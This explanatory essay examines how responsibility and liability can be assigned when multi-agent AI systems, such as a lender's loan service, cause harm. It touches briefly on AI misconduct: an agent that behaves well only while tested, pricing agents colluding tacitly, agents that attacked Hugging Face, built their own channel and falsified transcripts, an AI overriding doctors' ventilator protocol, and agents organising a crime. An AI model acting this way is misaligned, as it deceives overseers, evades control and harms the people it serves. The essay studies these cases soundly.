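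Whether someone owes an explanation depends on their position. A branch manager has to explain what her staff did while she was on holiday, even if she did nothing wrong. In the usual process, as Cranefield and Oren describe it, one party gives an account, another questions it, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and may demand a remedy, which need not be a punishment. The lender could move the café owner to the cheaper loan, refund what she has overpaid, or change its rules so the same thing doesn't happen to others. It may owe her the refund even if nobody there was careless.

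Someone who claims that nobody is responsible for what an AI system did may therefore be right that nobody is to blame, but wrong that nobody owes an explanation or compensation.

### Many hands, gaps and voids

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* reports that the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart distinguish two forms of the problem. People may be unable to find out who was responsible after something goes wrong, or a task may need joint action that nobody has the job of starting. The loan service had both problems. Several people's ordinary rules produced the steering, and no one had the job of comparing the loans that low-income and high-income applicants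 received.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias raised a different difficulty, which he called a responsibility gap. The maker of an ordinary machine can answer for it because they know what it will do. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to data, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict it. If it does harm, perhaps nobody had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided this gap into four. In the loan service, a culpability gap arises if the steering was wrong but no one deserves blame. A moral accountability gap arises if the lender's staff can't explain to the café owner, or to themselves, why she got the costly loan. A public accountability gap would arise if the lender were a state bank and citizens couldn't get an explanation from the officials in charge. An active responsibility gap arises if the people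 who build and run the service don't know that they have a duty to prevent such harm, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2011) used the term "responsibility void" for a committee decision that no individual member can be held responsible for. Like the three scoring models, three loan officers who vote separately on income and debts could create one by approving a loan that two of them would have refused.

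None of these problems requires an incoherent composite.

| Problem | What produces it | Can it arise with one unified agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Many contributors | Yes, because many people design, train, sell and use the agent |
| Gap in blame | Nobody could foresee or control the behaviour | Yes, if the agent learns or hides its aims |
| Gap in explanation | Unreadable reasoning or scattered records | Yes, if its reasoning is unreadable |
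| Gap in active responsibility | Nobody accepts the duty to prevent harm | Yes |
| Void | A rule that combines several decisions | Only among the people who govern it |

Incoherence makes some responsibility gaps worse. If the credit-scoring agent's answers vary from run to run, nobody can foresee which applicants it will wrongly refuse, but the lender can still measure how often it does so. A lender that knows its service wrongly refuses one applicant in a thousand can't plead ignorance when one of them complains. It would have a much better excuse if a unified agent had recognised every test and behaved well until the tests stopped. To the extent that blame depends on knowledge, the deceptive unified agent leaves a larger gap than the erratic composite.

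### Measuring how decisive each contribution was

One response to many hands is to calculate how much each contribution mattered. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask how many other things would have had to change before one party's act became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k).

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the score would have been 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the candidate is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted against the candidate have a degree of 0, because they didn't cause the victory.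 The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

For example, suppose one engineer wrote the loan service's starting rule, which makes the orchestrator begin with whichever loan the offer mentioned. A colleague wrote the missing-accounts rule, which makes it move on to the costly loan when an applicant leaves out her accounts. Of every 100 low-income applicants, 70 get the costly loan. If applicants are equally likely to leave out their accounts whichever offer they receive, the 70 divide as follows.

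| Applicants who got the costly loan | Number | Degree for the starting rule | Degree for the missing-accounts rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer mentioned the costly loan; would have sent accounts | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Offer mentioned the cheaper loan; left out accounts | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Offer mentioned the costly loan; would have left out accounts | 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the last 20, either rule would have led to the costly loan on its own. Neither engineer could have prevented it alone, so each rule gets a half.

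The missing-accounts engineer might object that his rule never ran for those 20 people, because the orchestrator had already chosen the costly loan. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. In a simple model that records only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a more detailed model that also records whose rock hit, Billy's degree falls to 0 and Suzy's can rise to 1. In a more detailed model of the loan service, the missing-accounts engineer's degree could likewise fall to 0 for all 20 loans.

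Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, says there need not be a single right model, and regards this as a strength because people then argue about how best to describe what happened. That is fair, but it also means the two engineers can't settle their dispute with the formula, since each will propose the model that favours them.

If the credit-scoring agent had rejected the loan, the lender wouldn't have issued it, so the agent's approval has a degree of responsibility of 1 in all 70 cases. The same is true of the compliance agent's approval and even the borrower's signature. The formula measures whether a different act would have changed the outcome, but doesn't account for whose job it was to act differently. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to moral judgement. The formula also doesn't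 include how much harm the loan did or who profited from it.

#### Adding what people knew

Chockler and Halpern add a separate "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the rest have 0. If each thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of holding the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

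Suppose the missing-accounts engineer knew that half of the offers to low-income applicants mentioned the costly loan, but guessed that only 10 per cent of applicants would leave out their accounts. Using the simple model, his degree of blame for any one low-income applicant's loan is

0.5 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.075.

With the true figure of 40 per cent, the degree of blame is 0.30. If he could have found that figure by looking at last month's files, the café owner's lawyer will argue for 0.30. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, although the medical literature documents the risk. Calculating the degree of blame requires first deciding what the doctor should have known, which is usually the main dispute.

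#### Shares that add up

Shares that add up to the total are more useful for dividing a repair bill. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds to an outcome over every order in which the parties could join.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with a probability of 0.8 and the second with a probability of 0.4. The first car's failure to brake would have raised the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car had braked, and from 0.2 to 1 if it had not. The first car's share of responsibility is the average of these two increases, 0.64. The second car's share is lower, at 0.24, because braking was less likely to stop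 it. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked.

The same method assigns 40 of the 70 costly loans to the starting rule and 30 to the missing-accounts rule. That might be a reasonable way for two suppliers to divide the cost of refunds, but it doesn't show that either engineer deserves blame. Mu and Najib say they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility.

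### A claimed proof that accountability must fail

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that once AI agents are autonomous enough, nobody can allocate responsibility properly among the individuals involved. They require an allocation to meet four conditions:

1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome have a share of the responsibility.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome when they acted.
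3. At least one share is larger than some chosen minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The proof concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence one another. For example, a reviewer at the lender might overrule the orchestrator, which then adjusts its later decisions to what she is likely to accept. Each AI agent in the loop gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. This is the fraction of its behaviour that its supervisor wouldn't approve, multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that the supervisor couldn't infer. Let A be the lowest score in the loop.

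Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend on the whole loop, and that nobody in it can foresee them with a probability above 1 − A. If the loop has n members, their shares can't add up to more than n(1 − A). But the shares must add up to 1, which is impossible when

A > 1 − 1/n.

With three members, the limit on A is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, no member's share can exceed 0.3, so the three shares add up to at most 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

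#### Problems with the conditions

The arithmetic is simple and correct, but the second condition is hard to accept. Suppose a man drives much too fast through a village, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and he kills a pedestrian. The condition limits his share of responsibility to 0.0001. The shares then can't add up to 1 unless other people could have foreseen the death far better than he could, so accountability has "failed" even though no AI was involved. Most people would say he is fully to blame, because he should have known he was taking a serious risk. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a proper allocation always exists below their limit, but they get this result by assuming that the parties' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1.

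The proof also seems to have a gap, because people can foresee common outcomes without knowing how the agents reason. A manager who knows that 70 per cent of low-income applicants get the costly loan can give that result a probability of 0.7, however autonomous the agents are. Part of the derivation in the appendix includes this base rate, but the bound in the main argument omits it. The omission matters less for a rare outcome, but then the condition has the same problem as in the driver example.

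The formula also conflicts with the problem of many hands. Under it, the limit rises from 0.5 with two members to 0.9 with ten, so accountability is easier in a larger loop because each member has to carry less responsibility. The members include the AI agents. If a doctor and two programs could all foresee a patient's death equally well, the allocation that Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend would assign two thirds of the responsibility to the programs, from which the patient's family could get neither an apology nor money.

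#### How far it fits real deployments

The theorem applies only to systems with a loop that contains both people and AI agents. It doesn't cover a service that passes its results forward to a person who then decides, however autonomous its agents are. The theorem also requires that the channels between the loop's members stay fixed during the period under study, and that their adjustments to one another settle into one stable state. The agents that attacked Hugging Face set up their own message board, so their channels didn't stay fixed. The proof treats each agent's behaviour as a mixture of what a human would approve and what the agent does on its own. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that this assumption suits language-model agents that use tools, and they offer a weaker one for other systems.

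No one has shown that a deployed system exceeds the limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga introduce the problem with the example of an AI system that moves ventilators between hospital patients against the doctors' protocol, and say that existing frameworks can't identify who is accountable when a patient dies. But their simplified version of this system scores 0.175, far below its limit of 0.67. Their example of a trading firm scores 0.62, also below the limit, and exceeds it only after they raise its agents' autonomy. These scores are invented inputs. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems to check that the software agrees with the formulas, and acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the model fits real systems.

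The paper says that transparency and audits can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But its autonomy score falls when a supervisor can infer more of what an agent believes, so transparency could bring a system below the limit. The paper also concedes that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The theorem is a conditional result about dividing responsibility among individuals, and it leaves open whether somebody can answer for the whole.

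### Answering for the decision to use the system

Several philosophers think that learning machines create no responsibility gap, or at least no troubling one. Daniel Tigard argues that people can still hold one another responsible when AI is involved, including by demanding that somebody put things right. Sven Nyholm compares a robot or self-driving car to a subordinate working under human supervisors, who are responsible because they set its goals, watch how it performs and can stop or change it.

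On this view, the café owner should start with the lender, not the scoring model or the engineers. The lender chose to let software select her loan, knowing that it couldn't predict every selection, so it can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't foresee this one.

This reply is strong when the user of a system took a risk it knew or should have known about. It is weaker if the lender tested the service carefully, monitored the right figures and still missed a rare fault. Blaming the lender would then be unfair, though it would still owe the café owner an explanation and probably a refund. The reply is also weaker when several organisations each made a sensible decision. For example, the borrower's agent and the lender's agents might together produce a bad contract, even though neither side decided to deploy the combined system.

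### Holding the firm responsible as one body

A customer cheated by a bank can complain to the bank without finding the clerk who did it, and a regulator can order the bank to pay before anyone knows which employee was at fault. Christian List and Philip Pettit give a philosophical basis for this practice, arguing that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with judgements and aims that differ from those of its members. In 2021 List compared AI systems to such groups. He suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has agreed to accept liability for them.

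Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, also compare groups of AI agents to corporations. They expect that agents with complementary skills may together do things none could do alone, and that some groups will act as coherent entities. But they warn that the problem of many hands makes accountability hard to track in large systems of agents, where central oversight may be impossible.

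The comparison with firms works well for the loan service, because a firm owns it. The lender has money, an address and directors who can speak for it, so it can be held accountable. It is still responsible for the service if the four agents work at cross purposes, just as a badly run bank is responsible for departments that contradict each other.

Holding the whole system responsible works much less well for a loose market of agents with many owners. Such a market may have no common account to pay compensation from, nobody to speak for it and no procedure for changing how it operates. If it is also incoherent, it probably isn't a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, because it has no stable judgements of its own. The problem then comes from both incoherence and the lack of a single owner. A coherent market of AI agents would be a better candidate for a group agent, but a customer such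 as a café owner would still have trouble getting a refund from it.

Firms also respond to penalties in ways that AI agents may not. A fine costs shareholders money and gives managers who want to keep their jobs a reason to prevent another. The credit-scoring agent loses nothing when the lender pays, so the penalty can improve the agent's behaviour only if it leads someone to change it. The lender therefore still has to assign responsibility internally.

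*Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish organisations that fund clinical research, describes how an organisation can hold its highest-ranked person responsible, everyone involved as a group, or each individual. The study warns that when a whole group is responsible for a task, it may become nobody's task. A lender that pays a fine without establishing who should have checked its loans could easily repeat the mistake.

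### Duties assigned before any harm

Organisations can avoid much of the search for a culprit by deciding in advance who must prevent what. Cranefield and Oren describe a common business tool, the RACI matrix, which lists for each activity who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Several people may be responsible for doing the work, but only one is accountable. That person can approve or veto the activity and must answer for it.

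If the lender applied this separately to marketing, scoring, compliance and orchestration, it could complete every entry and still make no one responsible for the steering. It also needs to name a manager who is accountable for which loan each applicant gets. She could compare the results for low-income and high-income applicants every month and suspend the costly loan if the gap grew too wide. She would owe an explanation for the steering even if neither engineer could have foreseen how the two rules would combine. If she never ran the comparison, she would also deserve some blame.

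Cranefield and Oren tell a fictional story that shows how accounts can lead to improvements without a culprit. After an earthquake, a supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map, so its delivery is hours late. The human operator questions each robot and learns that the supply robot could request a new map only if the old one was at least a day out of date. Its map was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour and postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often. A few days later, several drones stop working because of the missed maintenance. The operator's supervisor asks for another account, finds that the operator hadn't consulted a technician, and makes consultation compulsory. Each robot had a defensible reason for its actions, and the inquiry was useful because someone had the authority to change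 the rules.

Even when duties are assigned, there may be harms for which nobody deserves blame. The manager at the lender, for example, might run a sensible comparison every month and still miss a harm that it wasn't designed to find. Accountability also has a drawback, because people who expect to justify their decisions tend to become more cautious, as the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen observed. For a lender, this may mean refusing sound but unusual applicants.

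### Blame that lands on the nearest operator

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when a complex automated system fails, blame will fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where investigators put much of the blame on the operators, although the control room displayed misleading information.

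The same pattern appeared again in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame because she had been looking away from the road, but Uber had designed her job, which was the tedious one of watching a system that usually needed no help.

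The person at the lender most likely to be blamed is the reviewer who approved the café owner's loan. Her name is on the file, and her degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's formula would be 1, because her refusal would have stopped the loan. But if she and one colleague had to review every application, she had less than four minutes for this one, and nothing in the file recorded that the café owner also qualified for the cheaper loan. She didn't know enough to use her veto well, and she didn't have time to find out more.

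Naming an accountable person can create the same injustice. If the lender makes a junior manager accountable for the final choice of loan but doesn't let her see the suppliers' logs or suspend a product, it has only chosen in advance whom to blame. The same risk exists with a unified agent when a person has to approve its decisions without understanding them. It may be greater in a composite, because the last person to approve a decision is easy to identify, while the people who wrote the rules that shaped it are spread across several companies. To be fair to the accountable person, the lender has to give her the information, time and authority to prevent the harm, and make its senior managers answer for any of these she lacked.

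## Tracing a harm to an agent and to a liable party

To repair its loan service, a lender needs to know which agent caused a bad loan, while a borrower who wants her money back needs to know which person or company that agent was acting for. Reid and colleagues call the first task causal attribution and the second principal attribution. Either can succeed without the other. An investigator may establish that an agent deleted a file but be unable to tell which of the six departments sharing its account it was acting for. Or the investigator may know from the start that the lender runs all four agents but never learn which of them went wrong.

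### Three ways to lose the cause

According to Reid and colleagues, causal attribution can fail because the records have gaps, because the decisive step is hard to identify even in complete records, or because there was no decisive step.

Gaps in a log can be easy to overlook. Suppose the orchestrator's log contains the credit-scoring agent's estimate, a 4 per cent chance of default, but not the bank statement behind it. Nobody can tell whether the agent misread the right statement or read the wrong one. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) separates records that let an investigator replay a decision from records that let her judge it. In his example, a model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.72. A rule sends payments to a reviewer only if they score at least 0.75, so this one goes through, and it turns out to be fraudulent. Replaying the decision gives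 the same result. To find out what went wrong, the investigator also needs to know why somebody set the threshold at 0.75 and whether it suited payments of that type.

Solozobov lists six kinds of information that a record of a decision should hold, including the decision's context, its logic and any human override. He judges that a system of fixed rules supplies five of the six by design, while a system of AI agents fully supplies none. These ratings are one researcher's analysis, not measurements, but they fit the loan service, whose records are split among four suppliers' logs.

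The second kind of failure happens when the log is complete but runs to 130 steps, and each agent makes several small mistakes, most of them harmless.

In the third kind, diffuse causation, the harm arises from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues imagine several sellers in an online marketplace, each with an agent that sets prices to maximise profit. Each agent learns from watching the market that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level, although the agents never exchange messages and nobody told them to collude. Even with a perfect log of every price change, an investigator could attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together, not to any one of them.

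### Testing for the decisive error

Computer scientists have started to automate the search for the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it by asking whether correcting a mistake would have turned failure into success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Agent i's mistake at step t is a decisive error if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0.

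If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest one counts as the cause. The test resembles the "but for" test that lawyers use. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, a decisive error would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. The systems were trying to answer practical questions that required browsing the web or reading files. An algorithm designed all of the systems except Magentic-One, which people built by hand. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

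The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over the two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
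| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the agent did much better than chance, but the best method for finding the step did barely better than chance. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. Switching to the reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently improve the results.

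The verdicts were more useful in total than individually. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A lender could use such a tool to decide which agent to examine first, even if it couldn't trust the tool's verdict on any one loan.

Labelling by hand is slow, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the labelling too in *AgenTracer*. An analysing agent that knows the correct answer works through a failed run, proposes a small correction at each step and reruns everything that follows. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error. The team also corrupted single steps in successful runs, so when a run then failed, they knew which step had caused the failure.

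With these two procedures, the team produced more than 2,000 labelled failures and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. It beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18 per cent on Who&When. Existing multi-agent systems improved by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent when given its diagnoses, so the diagnoses were useful even when imperfect.

### What complete records add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that a developer could not reliably locate the fault from such logs in at least 21 per cent of the cases. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems and kept all inputs, outputs and tool use, along with each agent's configuration and a working copy of the system.

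An AI investigator that could search these records identified the right component in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. The figures rose to 66.7 and 33.3 per cent when it could also rerun the system from a suspected step. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it identified the right component in 54 per cent and the right step in 17 per cent.

Reid and colleagues treat the first two kinds of failure as problems to fix with better record-keeping. These results only partly support that view. With complete records, the investigator found nearly twice the share of steps, but still missed about two thirds of them. *DCFA* (September 2026) reports that existing methods still do worse on long records.

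The higher figure for components also needs care because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. If the lender used a tool with 66 per cent accuracy to bill its suppliers for 100 failures, about 34 bills would go to the wrong company. The investigator also did better when it had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, even with reruns, it found 60.6 per cent of components and 27.6 per cent of steps. A lender usually lacks that answer, because it may not learn for years whether a loan was sound.

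Using a single agent did not make the search much easier. One of the three systems, SWE-Agent, is a single coding agent with separate modules for jobs such as planning and using tools. With reruns, the investigator found the faulty module in 63.6 per cent of its failures and the faulty step in 34.1 per cent. The figures for the two multi-agent systems were about 68 and 33 per cent. The comparison is rough because the systems did different tasks, but it suggests that the length of the work matters at least as much as the number of agents.

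### What the definition misses

Suppose the credit-scoring agent reads a monthly income of £1,200 as £12,000 at step 4. The compliance agent, whose job is to check figures against the accounts, passes it at step 9. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the bad loan. Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule, the cause is the mistake at step 4, because it came first. Chen and colleagues would blame step 9, because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable and treat a mistake as recoverable while a later component has the job of catching it.

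The two rules assign blame to different suppliers from the same log. The choice between them depends on how far one company may rely on another's checks, which the lender should settle in its contracts. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also allows that several combinations of agent and step may pass the test in one failed run. The experts who labelled Chen and colleagues' runs often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

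The test sometimes finds no decisive mistake. In the steering example, either of two rules alone would have given some applicants the costly loan, so changing one rule and rerunning the file does not change the outcome. The test also misses omissions, such as the lender's failure to compare loans across income groups, because a log of the agents' actions contains no step where an omission could be corrected.

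Run-to-run variation can also lead an investigator to the wrong step. If a failed run would succeed 30 per cent of the time when simply rerun, a useless correction will seem to work 30 per cent of the time. AgenTracer's published procedure accepts the first correction whose rerun succeeds, so after five useless corrections there is an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^5) that it would already have picked the wrong step. An investigator can avoid this by rerunning each step many times, with and without the correction, and comparing the success rates. With 20 reruns of each version at every step, a log of 100 steps would need 4,000 reruns. The lender would need just as many reruns with a single erratic model.

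### Binding an agent to a named owner

Principal attribution has more reliable remedies. Reid and colleagues describe three ways an organisation can identify the agent at fault and still not know who should answer for it. The agent may have used an account shared by several people. It may work for several people without the log recording whose task it was doing. Or the organisation may never have linked the agent's identity to anyone.

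The remedy is to give each running agent its own identifier and link that identifier to a named person who answers for the agent's configuration and behaviour. An identifier for the model is not enough, since two copies of one model may be doing different jobs for different people. Agents also shouldn't use an employee's login, because the log would record their actions as the employee's. Companies can do all this with existing technology, by adding agents to the systems they use to manage staff access.

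Delegation makes a harm harder to trace. Suppose the marketing agent isn't allowed to open applicants' accounts, so it asks the credit-scoring agent, which is allowed to, to look something up. If the credit-scoring agent does so without checking whether the marketing agent had authority, security engineers call it a "confused deputy". If the log names only the credit-scoring agent, the investigator will trace the harm to the wrong owner. The log therefore has to include the original request and who authorised it.

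It also has to show when anyone checked that authority. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lets its buying agent spend up to $20,000, then notices a typing error and cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent has been negotiating for days and checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Everyone knows whose agent made the purchase, but they dispute whether the company authorised it.

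### One organisation, several, or strangers

The difficulty of attributing a harm depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments where agents interact with unfamiliar agents and nobody is in charge.

If the lender runs all four agents itself, it can make them log in one format, issue their identifiers, keep old versions and replay any file. No other company can refuse it access. The principal is never in doubt, and the lender is responsible for closing any gap in the records. Attribution is therefore mostly record-keeping, although causation can still be diffuse and a single step hard to pick out. But the organisation has to set up these records beforehand. OpenAI governed every agent in the Hugging Face attack, yet it took nine days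 to discover that the attackers were its own, and some of the transcripts contained false entries.

The second setting might be a marketplace where borrowers' agents negotiate with several lenders' agents. Each company can read only its own logs, so an investigator may be unable to trace a decision beyond one company. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, with each company cryptographically signing the record of what its own agents did. The signature prevents the company from changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. The marketplace's members also need to agree in advance how to settle disputes and divide liability. A lender whose four suppliers run their agents on their own servers is closer to this setting than it may realise, and it should secure access to their logs before signing the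 contracts.

In an open environment, nobody has the authority to issue identities to everyone. An agent that cheats one lender can approach the next under a new name, or create fake customers to vouch for it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners. The figures don't show whether each owner ran about 90 agents on average or many agents had no traceable owner.

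Engineers have already written technical standards for identities that a stranger can verify, but there is no issuer that everyone trusts. Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, a free service whose certificates made secure connections nearly universal on the web. Revoking credentials is also difficult, because without a central authority no one can reliably tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents. Until someone solves these problems, a lender can refuse to deal with any agent that has no verified owner, though this will turn some honest borrowers away.

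Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an extreme scenario in which a user instructs a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people through online labour platforms to do the physical work. A platform called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for errands. In another scenario, nobody knows who the user is. The police may find a hired courier, who may not have known that a parcel was part of a crime. Identifying the agent would not help much, since the law treats it as software that cannot have a guilty mind.

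Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. He would also hold developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. This would reduce the number of crimes for which nobody is held responsible. But if the user stays anonymous, the worker is again the easiest person to punish, and whether that is fair would depend on what counts as common knowledge.

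### What a claimant has to prove

Civil law can spare an injured person some of this work by letting her claim against a company without finding the agent responsible.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. A manufacturer that took every care is still liable for harm from a defective product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts deciding this must consider whether the product keeps learning after release and the effect it may suffer from other products that people can be expected to connect to it.

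A claimant can claim against the manufacturer of the whole product without identifying the faulty component. If a defective component made the product defective, its maker is liable too, but the claimant has to identify the component to claim against that maker. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, she can recover the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost.

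The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

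These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the claimant did not use professionally, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The café owner couldn't use the Directive to recover the extra interest on her loan, even if she lived in the EU. She would have to rely on her contract, lending law or discrimination law, which differ by country.

A second EU law might have helped the café owner. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, covering any kind of damage that national law recognises. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. She would generally have had to show that a particular defendant had breached a duty of care, but she would not have needed to find a faulty component.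 The directive would have been most useful against the four suppliers, with whom she has no contract. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, having announced in February 2025 that it would do so because it saw no prospect of agreement.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to compensation and no presumptions. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may argue that someone else was at fault. One of the lender's suppliers could therefore still blame another supplier, but not its own agent's autonomy.

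| Law | Status | Must the claimant identify the faulty component? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No, against the manufacturer of the whole product; yes, against a component's maker |
| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | No, but she would generally have had to show a particular defendant's breach of duty |
| California AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Depends on the law under which she brings her claim |

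### Four suppliers or one model

To compare the two kinds of system under the EU Directive, suppose that in 2027 a lender in the EU releases an app under its own name. The app copies bank statements from an applicant's phone and deletes the copies after the loan decision. One day it also deletes her family photographs, and she pays €1,800 to recover them.

If the app consists of agents from four suppliers, she can claim against the lender, which counts as the manufacturer because the app carries its name. She has to show that the app destroyed the photographs, but she doesn't have to show whether the orchestrator gave a vague order or another agent misread a clear one. The lender may be liable even if each agent acted reasonably and only the combination did harm, because the court judges the safety of the app as a whole. An erratic fault needn't defeat her claim. If the app deletes photographs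 once in 10,000 runs, she would struggle to reproduce the deletion, but she could argue that it was an obvious malfunction.

To recover the money from a supplier, the lender then has to show which agent was at fault, and current fault-finding tools are unlikely to settle the dispute. If the lender is bankrupt, the applicant has to make that case herself, with help from the rules on disclosure and presumptions. A supplier can also avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the lender's instructions. The composite therefore gives her up to five companies to claim against, but claims against four of them are hard to win.

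If one developer builds the whole app around a single model and sells it under its own name, no other supplier can share the blame. The claimant's case is simpler, but she has only that company to pay her. If the lender builds its own app around the developer's model, the model is a component, and her situation is the same as the first one, except with two companies instead of five. The two products differ in how many companies made them and whose name they carry. Whether the app pursues one stable goal hardly affects her claim.

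Her position is weakest when no company assembled the system that harmed her. Suppose her personal agent, made by another company, instructs the lender's app to "clear everything from the application", and the app deletes the photographs because the agent had put them in the same folder. Nobody manufactured the combination, so she would have to show that at least one of the two products was defective, and the court would consider whether its maker should have expected it to be used with the other. If both were as safe as people are entitled to expect, neither company would be liable under the Directive, and she would bear the €1,800 herself unless some other law helped her.
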